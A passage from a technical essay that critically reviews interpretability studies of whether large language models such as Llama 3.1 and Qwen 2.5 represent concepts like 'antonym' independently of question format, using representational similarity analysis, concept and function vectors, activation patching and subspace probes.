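Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. RSA describes a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Researchers test a hypothesis by comparing the distances it predicts with the measured ones. Because RSA only uses distances within each system, it can compare a brain with a computer model even though no neuron corresponds to any particular number in the model. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* gives the example of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which differ enormously in area but could still have similar layouts.

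Four prompts are enough to show how the method works on an attention head. These are shortened versions from the slides of Opiełka and colleagues:

- Antonym, open-ended: happy → sad, big → ?
- Antonym, multiple choice: happy → (a) funny (b) sad, big → (a) small (b) smart
- Category, open-ended: Rio → city, cat → ?
- Category, multiple choice: Rio → (a) state (b) city, cat → (a) animal (b) color

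The first step is to record the head's output at the last token of each prompt and compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. The result is the similarity matrix. With made-up numbers for a head A, it might look like this:

| | Antonym, open | Antonym, MC | Category, open | Category, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | | | |
| Antonym, MC | 0.7 | 1 | | |
| Category, open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | |
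| Category, MC | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The upper half would only repeat the lower half, and the diagonal compares each prompt with itself, so six numbers matter.

The second step is to write down a design matrix, which shows what a perfect concept head would look like. It has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same concept, whatever their formats, and a 0 for every other pair. Opiełka and colleagues use a second design matrix for question type, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that are both open-ended or both multiple choice.

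| Pair | Same concept | Same question type | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym MC | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Category open, category MC | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Antonym open, category open | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Antonym MC, category MC | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Antonym open, category MC | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Antonym MC, category open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last step is to measure how well the similarities follow the design matrix, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ. This replaces the values in each column by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. From top to bottom, head A's similarities have the ranks 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1. In the concept column, the two 1s share the rank 5.5 and the four 0s share 2.5. Each set of ranks averages 3.5. Multiplying the two deviations from 3.5 for each pair and adding the products gives 12, and the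 sums of squared deviations are 17.5 and 12, so

ρ = 12 / √(17.5 × 12) ≈ 0.83

This is head A's concept score. It's the highest score possible with these six pairs unless some similarities are tied, because the design matrix has only two distinct values while the similarities have six. Head A's question-type score is 0.

Head B has the similarities from the constructed example in the discussion of cosine similarity, where open-ended and multiple-choice vectors contain exactly the same concept component and a much larger format component. Its question-type score is 0.87, but its concept score is 0 because the same-concept pairs rank above the pairs that share neither concept nor format and below the pairs that share a format, and the two effects cancel. A head can therefore have a low concept score even if it represents the concept identically in every format, because the format outweighs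 the concept in its output.

Opiełka and colleagues computed the concept score of every head over all 1,050 prompts, which form 550,725 pairs. With seven concepts, only 14% of the pairs share one, which limits the concept score to about 0.60 if no similarities are tied. The maximum for question type is about 0.86, so a head's two scores are not directly comparable. The concept score also reflects more than similarity between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, since only 45% of the same-concept pairs match one with the other. A third of the same-concept pairs have the same format, and the rest differ only in language.

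As a result, a head can get a positive concept score even if it represents nothing in common between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Suppose a head groups prompts by concept within each question type, but any two prompts of the same type are more similar than any two of different types. The head scores about 0.18 if the concept has no effect on similarity across question types, and about 0.30 if it has the same effect there as in head B. Both scores are well below the maximum of 0.60, and P4 is about the difference between them.

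### What the top-scoring heads represent

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the K heads with the highest concept scores, so it differs from a function vector only in how the heads are ranked. The 2025 preprint used the top three heads for both sizes of Llama 3.1. The conference paper's similarity matrices use the same number of heads for both kinds of vector, between one and five depending on the model.

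In all four models, concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower question-type scores than function vectors, and this held for different values of K. In Llama 3.1 70B, the matrix of concept vectors has seven blocks, one for each concept, and each block includes all three formats.

The grouping is not perfect. Concept vectors from the same question type have a mean cosine of 0.55 in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues take this as a sign that some information about the format remains, which is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't establish it. By the same reasoning as for the 0.90, pairs of these vectors with different concepts must average at least about 0.48, so they must share something other than the concept. That could be the format, or something common to all 1,050 prompts, such as a task with solved examples. The average cosine for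 pairs that differ in both concept and question type would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not include it.

The lower figure makes cosine similarity more informative for concept vectors, because a shared concept could raise the cosine between formats by up to 0.45, compared with about 0.10 for function vectors.

The preprint reports that, for the antonym and category prompts, concept vectors for the same concept had a mean similarity of 0.8 between languages (an angle of about 37 degrees) and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts (about 46 degrees). The vectors are far from identical, so they are not strictly invariant, as Opiełka and colleagues concede, but they are not nearly orthogonal either. They did meet the specificity test, because they were more similar within each concept than between the two.

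How concept vectors group prompts also depends on the number of solved examples in the prompt. With one example, concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B group mainly by surface features, much as function vectors do. With two, they group almost as they do with five. Concept scores and the model's accuracy rise together up to about five examples and then level off. This fits the idea that the heads detect the relation the examples share, since a single pair like "happy" and "sad" fits more than one relation.

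The heads that rank highest for verbal concepts are in the early to middle layers. Opiełka and colleagues also scored heads for other attributes. The heads for question type and for whether the answer is already in the prompt are early in the network, while those for language and the kind of answer (a word or a letter) are late. If multiple choice is a different task, as the objection to P2 claims, the model seems to represent the difference early.

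### Correct vectors behind wrong answers

Opiełka and colleagues compared concept vectors from 168 open-ended prompts that the model answered correctly with those from 132 that it answered incorrectly. They left out multiple choice because the model answered over 90% of those items correctly. Even when the model answered incorrectly, the concept vector could still group with the correct concept. They infer that the heads work as feature detectors, identifying the concept whether or not later layers use it.

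This shows that the heads don't merely reflect the answer the model is about to give, but it is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word or its first token. "Salty" has several reasonable opposites, including "sweet", "fresh" and "bland", and a model that gives an unexpected one has still applied the concept. Opiełka and colleagues mention ambiguous items and uncertainty about a particular word as possible causes of the errors. Both could occur even if the model used the concept. To separate these errors from failures to use the concept, someone would have to check how many of the 132 wrong answers were at least the right kind of word.

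### "Previous" and "next"

The same search failed for two other concepts in the preprint, "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues call these abstract concepts, in contrast to verbal ones like antonym. They presented each of them in three ways. One used items from familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday or seven → eight. The other two used made-up sequences of letters or words in which a star marks a position. For example, the sequence

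. a c . * b . d

has the answer c for "previous", because c is the last letter before the star.

No attention head had a concept score above 0.16 for "previous" and "next", while the best head for verbal concepts reached 0.75. The different numbers of concepts don't explain the gap, because the maximum possible score is about 0.87 for the two abstract concepts and 0.82 for the three verbal ones.

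Yet Llama 3.1 70B did well on some of these tasks, with 98% accuracy on the familiar lists and 62% on the made-up sequences. Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday may not require a concept of "next" that also covers letters around a star, because the model could have learned each list separately in training.

Opiełka and colleagues connect this to letter-string puzzles. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". They took prompts from earlier research that spell out an alphabet in an unusual order, so the model has to apply "next" to a new list. Llama 3.1 70B got 35% right with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters permuted, 5% with five and 0% with ten or more. With an alphabet of symbols it got 15% right, where guessing would give 10%. They describe 20 prompts per alphabet, so the fall from 35% to 10% is a fall from 7 correct answers to 2. The concept vectors for "next"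 also formed a separate cluster for each kind of task.

These results suggest that the model has no general representation of "next", though there are other explanations. Recalling the day after Monday and finding a letter beside a star are very different tasks, even more different than answering an open question and choosing from a list. If the task accounts for much of a head's output, a shared component for "next" would be as hard to detect as the concept in head B. The vectors in the comparison with letter strings also came from heads selected for verbal concepts, and "next" might be represented in other heads. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might represent the two concepts in a nonlinear way that their method can't detect.

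The accuracy on familiar lists is the more interesting result for P4 because it shows that a model can answer almost every question about a relation in one format even when no single head groups prompts by that relation across formats. Good performance on antonyms is therefore not by itself evidence that the model relies on the antonym concept vector.

### How distinct are the two sets of heads?

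Opiełka and colleagues describe the heads behind function vectors and concept vectors as "largely distinct". They base this on the number of heads that appear in the top K of both rankings. This number needs a baseline, because two unrelated rankings also have few heads in common when K is small. If each ranking were a random selection of K heads out of N, the expected overlap would be

K × K/N = K²/N

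since each of the K heads in one list has a probability of K/N of being in the other. N is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 for the 8B model and 80 × 64 = 5,120 for the 70B model. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the corresponding numbers are 28 × 28 = 784 for the 7B model and 80 × 64 = 5,120 for the 72B model. The table shows the observed overlap, followed by the overlap expected by chance in brackets.

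| Heads in each list (K) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.03) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.005) |
| 10 | 1 (0.10) | 0 (0.13) | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.02) |
| 20 | 1 (0.4) | 4 (0.5) | 0 (0.08) | 1 (0.08) |
| 50 | 12 (2.4) | 15 (3.2) | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.5) |
| 100 | 28 (9.8) | 39 (12.8) | 6 (2.0) | 13 (2.0) |

The top five heads in the two rankings don't overlap in any model. The vectors in the similarity matrices use at most five heads, so no concept vector there shares a head with the function vector of the same model. The two rankings clearly don't select the same heads, but we would also expect zero overlap by chance, so nothing here suggests that a high rank in one makes a high rank in the other less likely.

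For the top 100 heads, the overlap is about three times chance in three of the models and almost seven times chance in Qwen 2.5 72B. All four overlaps are significant by Opiełka and colleagues' test, which calculates how often two random selections would overlap at least as much. Heads with a larger causal effect thus tend to have higher concept scores than they would if the two properties were unrelated.

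This doesn't show that the two kinds of head work together, because both are concentrated in similar layers, which alone raises the expected overlap. If all the heads in both lists came from the same third of the layers, random selection within those layers would produce three times the overlap in the brackets. The lower ranks are also less meaningful for function vectors, because only a few heads have a clearly positive causal effect. The last row isn't quite comparable across models, because a hundred heads are 13% of the heads in Qwen 2.5 7B but only 2% in the two largest models.

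The word "distinct" calls for caution for another reason. A head that makes the model answer with a letter in one format and a word in another probably has a large format component, which lowers its concept score. Some function vector heads could therefore carry a format-independent concept and still rank far below the top five. The table shows that the heads where the concept dominates are different from the heads with the largest causal effect, but it doesn't show whether the latter also contain the concept.

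Both rankings average over all seven concepts, so they could also miss heads that specialise. For example, a head that detects antonyms but does little for plurals would be unlikely to reach the top of either list. Opiełka and colleagues point out that scoring each concept separately might reveal heads that represent only one concept.

### The selection objection

The concept score is used both to select the heads and to measure how well the resulting vectors group by concept, on the same 1,050 prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means selecting part of the data by a criterion relevant to the result and then testing the result on the same data. The selected heads have higher concept scores than the function vector heads by construction, so for vectors with one head, the comparison could only have come out this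 way. The lower question-type scores follow less automatically, but they also result partly from the selection, because one set of similarities can't closely match both design matrices.

The objection is weaker against the claim that such heads exist at all. If picking the best of thousands of heads were enough to produce a high score, it should also have produced one for "previous" and "next". The same kind of search in the same models found no head above 0.16 for those concepts, compared with 0.75 for verbal concepts, so the higher score is unlikely to be luck.

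Neither paper reports testing the selected heads on a concept or format that was left out of the selection, so it is uncertain how far the finding generalises. Such a test would be simple because the activations already exist. One could rank the heads without the plural prompts and then check whether the top heads also group plurals, or rank them on open-ended prompts alone and test the top heads on multiple-choice prompts.

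The heads may also respond to something that merely goes along with the concept. Present–past prompts contain many verbs and singular–plural prompts many nouns, in every language and in multiple choice, so a head that detected only the kinds of words in a prompt would group these two concepts very well. Antonyms and synonyms are a better test because their prompts can use much the same vocabulary. A similarity score for only antonyms and synonyms would therefore be informative.

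Two other results in the conference paper are partly independent of the selection. In a control that used words instead of letters as multiple-choice answers, concept vectors, unlike function vectors, did not cluster by format. This layout is new, but the concepts are the same and the questions are still multiple choice. When the model was steered on Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English made the Spanish antonym more likely. This shows an effect on the model's output, not just similarity between vectors, though the selection prompts already covered a second language for every concept.

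Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, applied the concept score to abstract patterns instead. Each prompt shows a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and the model has to supply the eighth word, "risk". The concept is the pattern, here AAABAAAB. The 1,200 prompts cover eight patterns, written in English words, German words or symbols, in both open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The words in each sequence are random, so they give no clue to the pattern, which removes the problem with verbs and nouns.

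Pinier and colleagues studied the concept heads in the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They computed the similarities among open-ended items and, separately, among multiple-choice items, then correlated the two sets. The correlation averaged 0.40 per head, so patterns that are similar in one format tend to be similar in the other. However, two unrelated codes would also produce a correlation if they had the same similarity structure. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh pointed out this ambiguity for numbers in the brain. The concept score is a stricter test because part of it compares vectors directly between formats.

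The two formats were also more alike than those in the study of antonyms. Both ended in "Answer:" and required a word, and they differed only in whether the prompt listed four options. Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads again on the new prompts, so they tested the method and not the original heads. They caution that using several alphabets and formats "does not prove format invariance or causal use". They do have some evidence of causal use. In all 17 models they tested, removing heads in order of concept score lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

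## Shared concept directions in the model's whole activation

The information about a concept could also be spread across so many attention heads and perceptrons that none of them ranks highly. Some researchers have therefore looked for format-independent concepts in the whole residual stream, without first selecting components.

A shared concept direction in the stream could undermine the argument. The stream includes the outputs of the function vector heads, and if the direction came from them, C1 would be false. If it came from elsewhere and the model used it to answer, P4 would be false. Finding a shared direction isn't enough to refute C2, because C2 fails only if the model uses that direction.

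### Eighteen concepts in six forms

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed 18 reasoning concepts in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation, and a structured list of steps. One of the concepts is modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and P together imply Q. In English, the example is an inference from rain to wet ground. In mathematical notation it is P → Q, P ⊢ Q, and in Python it is a function that returns q if p is true. Other concepts include the greatest common divisor, transitive ordering and mental rotation. Each concept has three instances with different numbers or names, for a total of 324 texts. The texts include the conclusions, so the models only had to read them.

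Yuan and Su recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in every layer of five models. They used representational similarity analysis to score how closely the similarities between these activations follow the texts' concepts and how closely they follow the texts' forms. The table gives the highest scores across all layers, along with the accuracy of a classifier tested on recognising concepts in a form it was not trained on.

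| Model | Concept score | Form score | Accuracy in a new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% |

The similarities clearly reflect form more than concept, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the two columns of scores, because the scores have different maximums. About 5% of the pairs of texts share a concept, so the concept score can reach at most about 0.39 if no similarities are tied. About 16% share a form, so the form score can reach 0.64. Mistral's concept score is therefore about half of its maximum, and its form score is about four fifths of its maximum.

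*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) reports an even more extreme case in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. The same logic-circuit problems appeared in 15 notations, and the notation explained 96.8% of the variance in the last layer's activations. This is partly expected because the activations were averaged over each prompt's tokens, and the notations use different tokens. Any effect of the problem itself that is the same in every notation can explain at most the other 3.2%. As with function vectors, a small share of the variance could still be enough to identify the content.

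### Training on one form and testing on another

Yuan and Su trained a linear classifier to tell the 18 concepts apart using the 54 texts in one form, then tested it on another form. This is a version of the readout test that Bernardi and colleagues used on monkeys' neurons. If the forms represented the concepts in unrelated ways, the classifier would do no better than guessing, which is right 1/18 of the time, or 5.6%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore good evidence that the forms have something in common. It may understate how much they share, because Yuan and Su do not mention subtracting each form's average first, and a large difference between those averages can make a linear classifier fail.

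Testing on a new form also avoids a common problem with classifiers of this kind, which can succeed by recognising a question's format instead of its concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to identify the type of reasoning in questions from three datasets. The datasets had different formats, so a probe could succeed by recognising the dataset. One control was to train an identical probe to name the dataset and see whether it did equally well. Yuan and Su's classifier can't use this shortcut, because every concept appears equally often in every form and the classifier sees only one form in training.

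But a classifier could be relying on simpler similarities between the forms, because the same three instances of each concept appear in all six. If the English text is about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the code and the mathematical notation presumably contain those numbers too, which the classifier could learn to recognise. The Python function for modus ponens is even called "modus_ponens". Training on two instances and testing on the third in a different form would remove most of this overlap, but Yuan and Su don't report such a test.

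The accuracy is also an average over all 15 pairs of forms, without a breakdown. Yuan and Su interpret the rise from 33% in GPT-2 XL to 53% in Qwen 2.5 3B as a possible qualitative change between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. However, nine of the 15 pairs involve Chinese or French, and GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so its lower accuracy may be due more to its training data than its size.

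### Extracting a ten-dimensional subspace

Yuan and Su then tried to isolate the part of the activation that represents the concept. They averaged each concept's activations over all six forms and all three instances, which gave 18 average vectors, one per concept. Every average contains the same mix of forms, so anything that depends only on the form contributes equally to all 18 and cancels out when one compares them.

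Yuan and Su then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 18 averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. They keep the first ten directions, which account for 85% to 87% of the variance between the averages, and call the space these directions span a format-agnostic reasoning subspace. An activation originally consists of between 1,600 and 4,096 numbers. Measuring how far it extends along each of the ten directions reduces it to ten numbers.

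In this subspace, the concept score rises to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its maximum of 0.39. The form score falls to between 0.01 and 0.12, and the classifier's accuracy in a new form rises to between 53% and 72%.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the method would produce them even if the model represented each form differently. If the model represented modus ponens along one direction in English prose and an unrelated one in Python, the average for modus ponens would contain both directions, so the subspace would include their sum. English and Python texts would then look alike in the subspace, because each would score highly along this sum through its own direction.

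A better test is to extract the subspace from some of the concepts and see whether it also separates the others. If the codes were unrelated, directions extracted from modus ponens and transitive ordering would not help to recognise mental rotation in a new form. With nine of the 18 concepts left out, accuracy on those nine was 29% to 43%. Yuan and Su compare this with a chance level of 5.6%, which is correct only if the classifier chose among all 18 concepts. If it chose among the nine, chance would be 11%. With three concepts left out, accuracy was 38% to 45% in the models they list, while guessing among three would give 33%. The subspace therefore probably generalises to new concepts, but how well is unclear. Yuan and Su did not leave out a form, which would have tested more directly whether the subspace is independent of form.

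### The missing effect in the patching test

Yuan and Su tested whether the model uses these ten directions by running it on a text in one form and copying in activations from the same concept in another form. They measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

| What they copied | Top-ten tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole activation at one layer | 44–56% |
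| The ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

Yuan and Su's patching experiment doesn't show that the model uses the concept subspace. They emphasise that copying the concept directions preserves far more of the output than copying the whole activation, but a patch that does nothing would score best on this measure. Replacing ten of several thousand dimensions leaves most of the activation intact, and copying ten random directions preserves the output even better than copying the concept directions.

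Yuan and Su acknowledge that the random patch has almost no effect. They argue that the concept directions are different because removing them changes the model's next-token probabilities. The KL divergence (0 means no change) is 0.43 in GPT-2 XL and between 0.05 and 0.14 in the other models. Removing five directions that represent the form produces a much larger divergence, between 0.70 and 2.02. This suggests that form affects the next token far more than the concept does, perhaps because the texts have already reached their conclusions.

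The reported figures also contain an error somewhere, because all five confidence intervals lie entirely below the values they belong to. For example, GPT-2 XL's overlap is 0.904, but its interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89.

Yuan and Su claim, based on the same measure, that models represent declarative and procedural reasoning differently. Copying the whole activation from English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the top tokens, averaged over layers, while copying it from English into code preserved only 16% to 22%. But copying it from English into Chinese preserved only 27% to 50%, even though both texts are declarative prose. A Chinese text usually continues in Chinese whatever its subject, so the overlap probably depends a lot on which tokens can follow in each form.

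A patch is more informative when it would have a visible effect if the model used the subspace. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the model infers a word such as "moon" from a description. They corrupted the prompt, restored only the part of the activation that lay in a subspace, and measured whether the correct word became more likely. A patch that does nothing scores zero on this measure. They also compared their subspace with random ones of the same size. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions. It was stable across sets of examples, but they did not test it across question formats.

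### Swapping concepts between languages

Another test is to copy in a different concept, which should change the model's output to that concept. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. One prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and another was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

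Researchers copied the last token's activation from a prompt asking for "book" in Italian into a prompt asking for "lemon" in Chinese. When they copied it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it answered "book" in Italian. At the last token, the output language therefore enters the residual stream at an earlier layer than the concept, and a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

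This result is compatible with two explanations. The model could represent the concept separately from the language, or it could have a different representation of "book" for each language and translate between them. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues took prompts with the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the activations at the word's last token. If each activation is a concept component z_C plus a language component z_ℓ, the average over k prompts is

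(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓ) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

Averaging a concept's activations across source prompts in different languages preserves the concept component while mixing the language components. If the representations were specific to each language, the average should be a confusing mixture. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the activation for the French word for "lemon" with this average, the probability of the correct Chinese word for the source concept stayed very high, and was higher than with a single source prompt. They found the same improvement in several other models.

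But one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included an activation for the word the model had to produce, which may explain some of the improvement. In a second experiment, which is less open to this objection, Dumas and colleagues inserted averages from translation prompts into prompts that asked for a definition. The English definitions were at least as good as those the model wrote when it was given the word directly, even though none of their source prompts used English. Averages from translation prompts also worked about as well as averages from definition prompts.

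Moving from translation to definition changes the task as well as the language, so this experiment comes closest to changing the question format. But the concepts are things like books and ants, not relations like "antonym", and the activations come from the word itself, before the model has to answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for "antonym" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They split the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model by the AI company Anthropic, into features, which are components that a separate network learns to extract and that often have a recognisable meaning. Anthropic reports in a summary of the work that asking for the "opposite of small" in different languages activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. Unlike the prompts of Opiełka and colleagues, this question names the relation, so the oppositeness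 feature might respond to the word "opposite" and its translations.

However, Lindsey and colleagues also found language-specific circuits, although the language-independent ones were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. They measured the overlap between languages by dividing the number of features active in both versions of a text by the number active in at least one. This measure may need correction, because Jermyn and Gurnee later found, in *Features & In-context learning*, that the overlap increases with the length of the text. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations, unrelated to the meaning, dominate the score.

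Newer work suggests that the amount of sharing depends on training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages used nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts. In GPT-2, translated pairs overlapped about as much as randomly paired sentences, while in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models they overlapped more. This fits the explanation that GPT-2 XL did badly in Yuan and Su's test because of its training data.

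### Differences between opposed concepts

Averaging over languages only blurs the language component. If every activation in a format contains the same format component, subtraction can remove it entirely. Write c and a for the components of two opposed concepts and b for the format component. Then

(c + b) − (a + b) = c − a

and the difference is the same in every format.

*From Stories to Features* uses this method for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as comforting and tormenting. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. The stories came in matched pairs with the same setup. Each concept vector is the average activation over the stories for one side minus the average for the other side, excluding the first 50 tokens of each story. The paper compares formats in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

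The researchers presented the stories in five ways: as plain text, under a heading that named both concepts, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply to a request for a short story, and as an assistant's reply to a request that named both concepts. Averaged over all concept pairs, the cosine similarity between vectors from two of these formats was between 0.897 and 0.983, depending on the model and the formats. These values correspond to angles of about 26 and 11 degrees, much smaller than the nearly right angles between function vectors.

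This comparison is much easier, however, because the formats are only wrappers around a story, and the activations come from the same story tokens each time. The model doesn't have to answer a question or choose from a list of options. But the plain-text and heading formats used base models and the other three used instruction-tuned ones, so some of the lower cosines partly reflect a difference between models.

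The wrappers make a real difference. Vectors from two separate halves of the stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, so random variation between stories is too small to explain values around 0.90. The researchers attribute the change to "a single shared shift" across concepts, because ten directions account for 71% to 75% of the total change, when they would account for less than 1% if the changes pointed in random directions. This supports a small number of shared directions, but not necessarily one.

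They also report that when two format changes move the same concept, the movements have a cosine of 0.47 to 0.59 with each other. I would be careful with this figure because, if both changes start from the same format, they share that format's random deviations. Three formats with independent deviations of equal size would then already give a cosine of 0.5.

Subtracting one side of a pair from the other cancels any shift that affects both equally, so the remaining shift must affect the two sides differently. This fits the pattern across concepts, where pairs about how a text is written, such as verbosity and terseness, changed the most between wrappers, while comforting and tormenting changed very little. The researchers suggest that a wrapper changes the register of the text, and that concepts related to register change with it.

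The tests across languages are more demanding because the story tokens differ. The researchers extracted vectors from four languages and used them to classify stories in the fifth, with a median AUROC of at least 0.997 in every model. These vectors had a cosine of about 0.95 with vectors from the fifth language alone. Changing which language model wrote the stories lowered the cosine further, to about 0.87, but the vectors still separated the stories almost perfectly.

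Researchers could apply the same subtraction to function vectors by computing Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score for pairs such as antonym and plural.

### The missing comparison with multiple choice

In these experiments, the form or language accounts for much of the activation, but researchers can still recover some information about the concept by training on one form and testing on another, by averaging, or by subtracting. This information mostly comes from the model reading a text or a word. Yuan and Su's texts are complete, the stories contain no questions, and Dumas and colleagues average activations at a word in the middle of the prompt. A model could represent a concept the same way whenever it reads about it, yet use one representation to produce an answer and another to choose one.

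None of these three studies compares open-ended questions with multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues do, but in the summed outputs of selected attention heads. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) comes closer to making the comparison in the whole activation. It tracks the model's state through the layers on factual questions and also asks the plain version of each question as multiple choice with four options. But it groups questions by their answer, such as the country India. Two questions with the same answer can involve different relations, such as where a town is and where a film comes from, so a shared state for "India" would not be a shared representation of either relation.

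A direct test would be to train a classifier on the whole residual stream from open-ended prompts and apply it to multiple-choice prompts, both at the last token and at the end of each option. The two formats should use different word pairs, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising words.

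## Which representations drive the model's answer

P4 is the premise that any format-independent representation the model uses to answer is in the function vectors. The model has such representations elsewhere, in its concept heads and probably in the residual stream as a whole, so P4 is false if the model uses any of them to answer. Researchers can test whether it does with three methods, which measure different things.

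| Test | What researchers do | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Copy an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one | Can this restore the answer? |
| Steering | Add a vector to the residual stream | Can this push the answer? |
| Ablation | Switch off part of the model | Does performance need this? |

These tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, removing one may not hurt performance because the other remains, even though patching either could restore the answer. A head that helps the model read the prompt may be essential for every task, even if it carries no information about antonyms. Steering gives the least direct evidence that a model uses a representation, because the model can respond to a vector that it never computes itself.

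### Patching activations between formats

Heads for function vectors (FVs) are ranked by patching within a format, where the clean and corrupted prompts are both open-ended or both multiple choice. This might favour heads tied to one format, so Opiełka and colleagues patched Llama 3.1 70B across formats. For example, they took a head's mean output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into a corrupted open-ended prompt. The table shows how much the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer on average, and how many of the five most effective heads also rank in the top five for FVs or concept vectors (CVs).

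| Activations from | Patched into | Largest effect of one head | Shared with FV | Shared with CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
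| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the output of one of the model's 5,120 heads with its mean from French prompts raised the probability of the right English answer by 41 percentage points. One function vector head, in layer 31, is in the top five for every combination, and no concept head is in the top five for any combination. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors are the primary causal mechanism in all the formats and that concept vectors do not appear to drive the model's behaviour in these tasks.

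The conclusion about concept vectors is stronger than the test supports, because the test patches only one head at a time. Suppose ten heads signal "antonym" equally strongly and later layers respond to the total. In a corrupted prompt none of them does, so restoring one head restores only a tenth of the total. Each head would then get a low score even if the ten together determined the answer. A head can also have a real effect without ranking in the top five.

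### Why multiple-choice activations help open-ended answers

The 0.23 in the second row is puzzling. Function vectors from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts point in almost unrelated directions, yet an attention head's output from multiple-choice prompts makes the right open-ended answer much more likely.

A small shared component could explain this. In the constructed cosine similarity example, two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 0.10 even though they contain the same concept component. A patch would carry that component into the open-ended prompt. It would also carry the multiple-choice format component, but only in one head, while the rest of the model still processes an open-ended question. If this is what happens, the function vector heads hold some format-independent information, and C1 is false.

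Alternatively, later layers might respond the same way to two different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar case in Gemma 3 12B, where a steering vector from one dataset worked on others even though it wasn't aligned with their vectors. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had little effect.

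The patch might also help by removing a harmful output. A corrupted prompt can make a head push towards a wrong answer, and replacing the head's output would stop this whatever the replacement contained. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives some evidence that heads can work against the right answer, dividing function vector heads into ones that support it and ones that oppose it. One head opposed the right answer on two rule-based tasks, but switching it off on vocabulary tasks made the correct antonym less likely.

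Patching in the multiple-choice mean for a different concept would help separate these explanations. If the mean for plurals restored answers to open-ended antonym questions just as well as the mean for antonyms did, the effect would not depend on the concept. Opiełka and colleagues do not report this control.

The reverse patch, from English open-ended prompts into multiple choice, gained only 2 points. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

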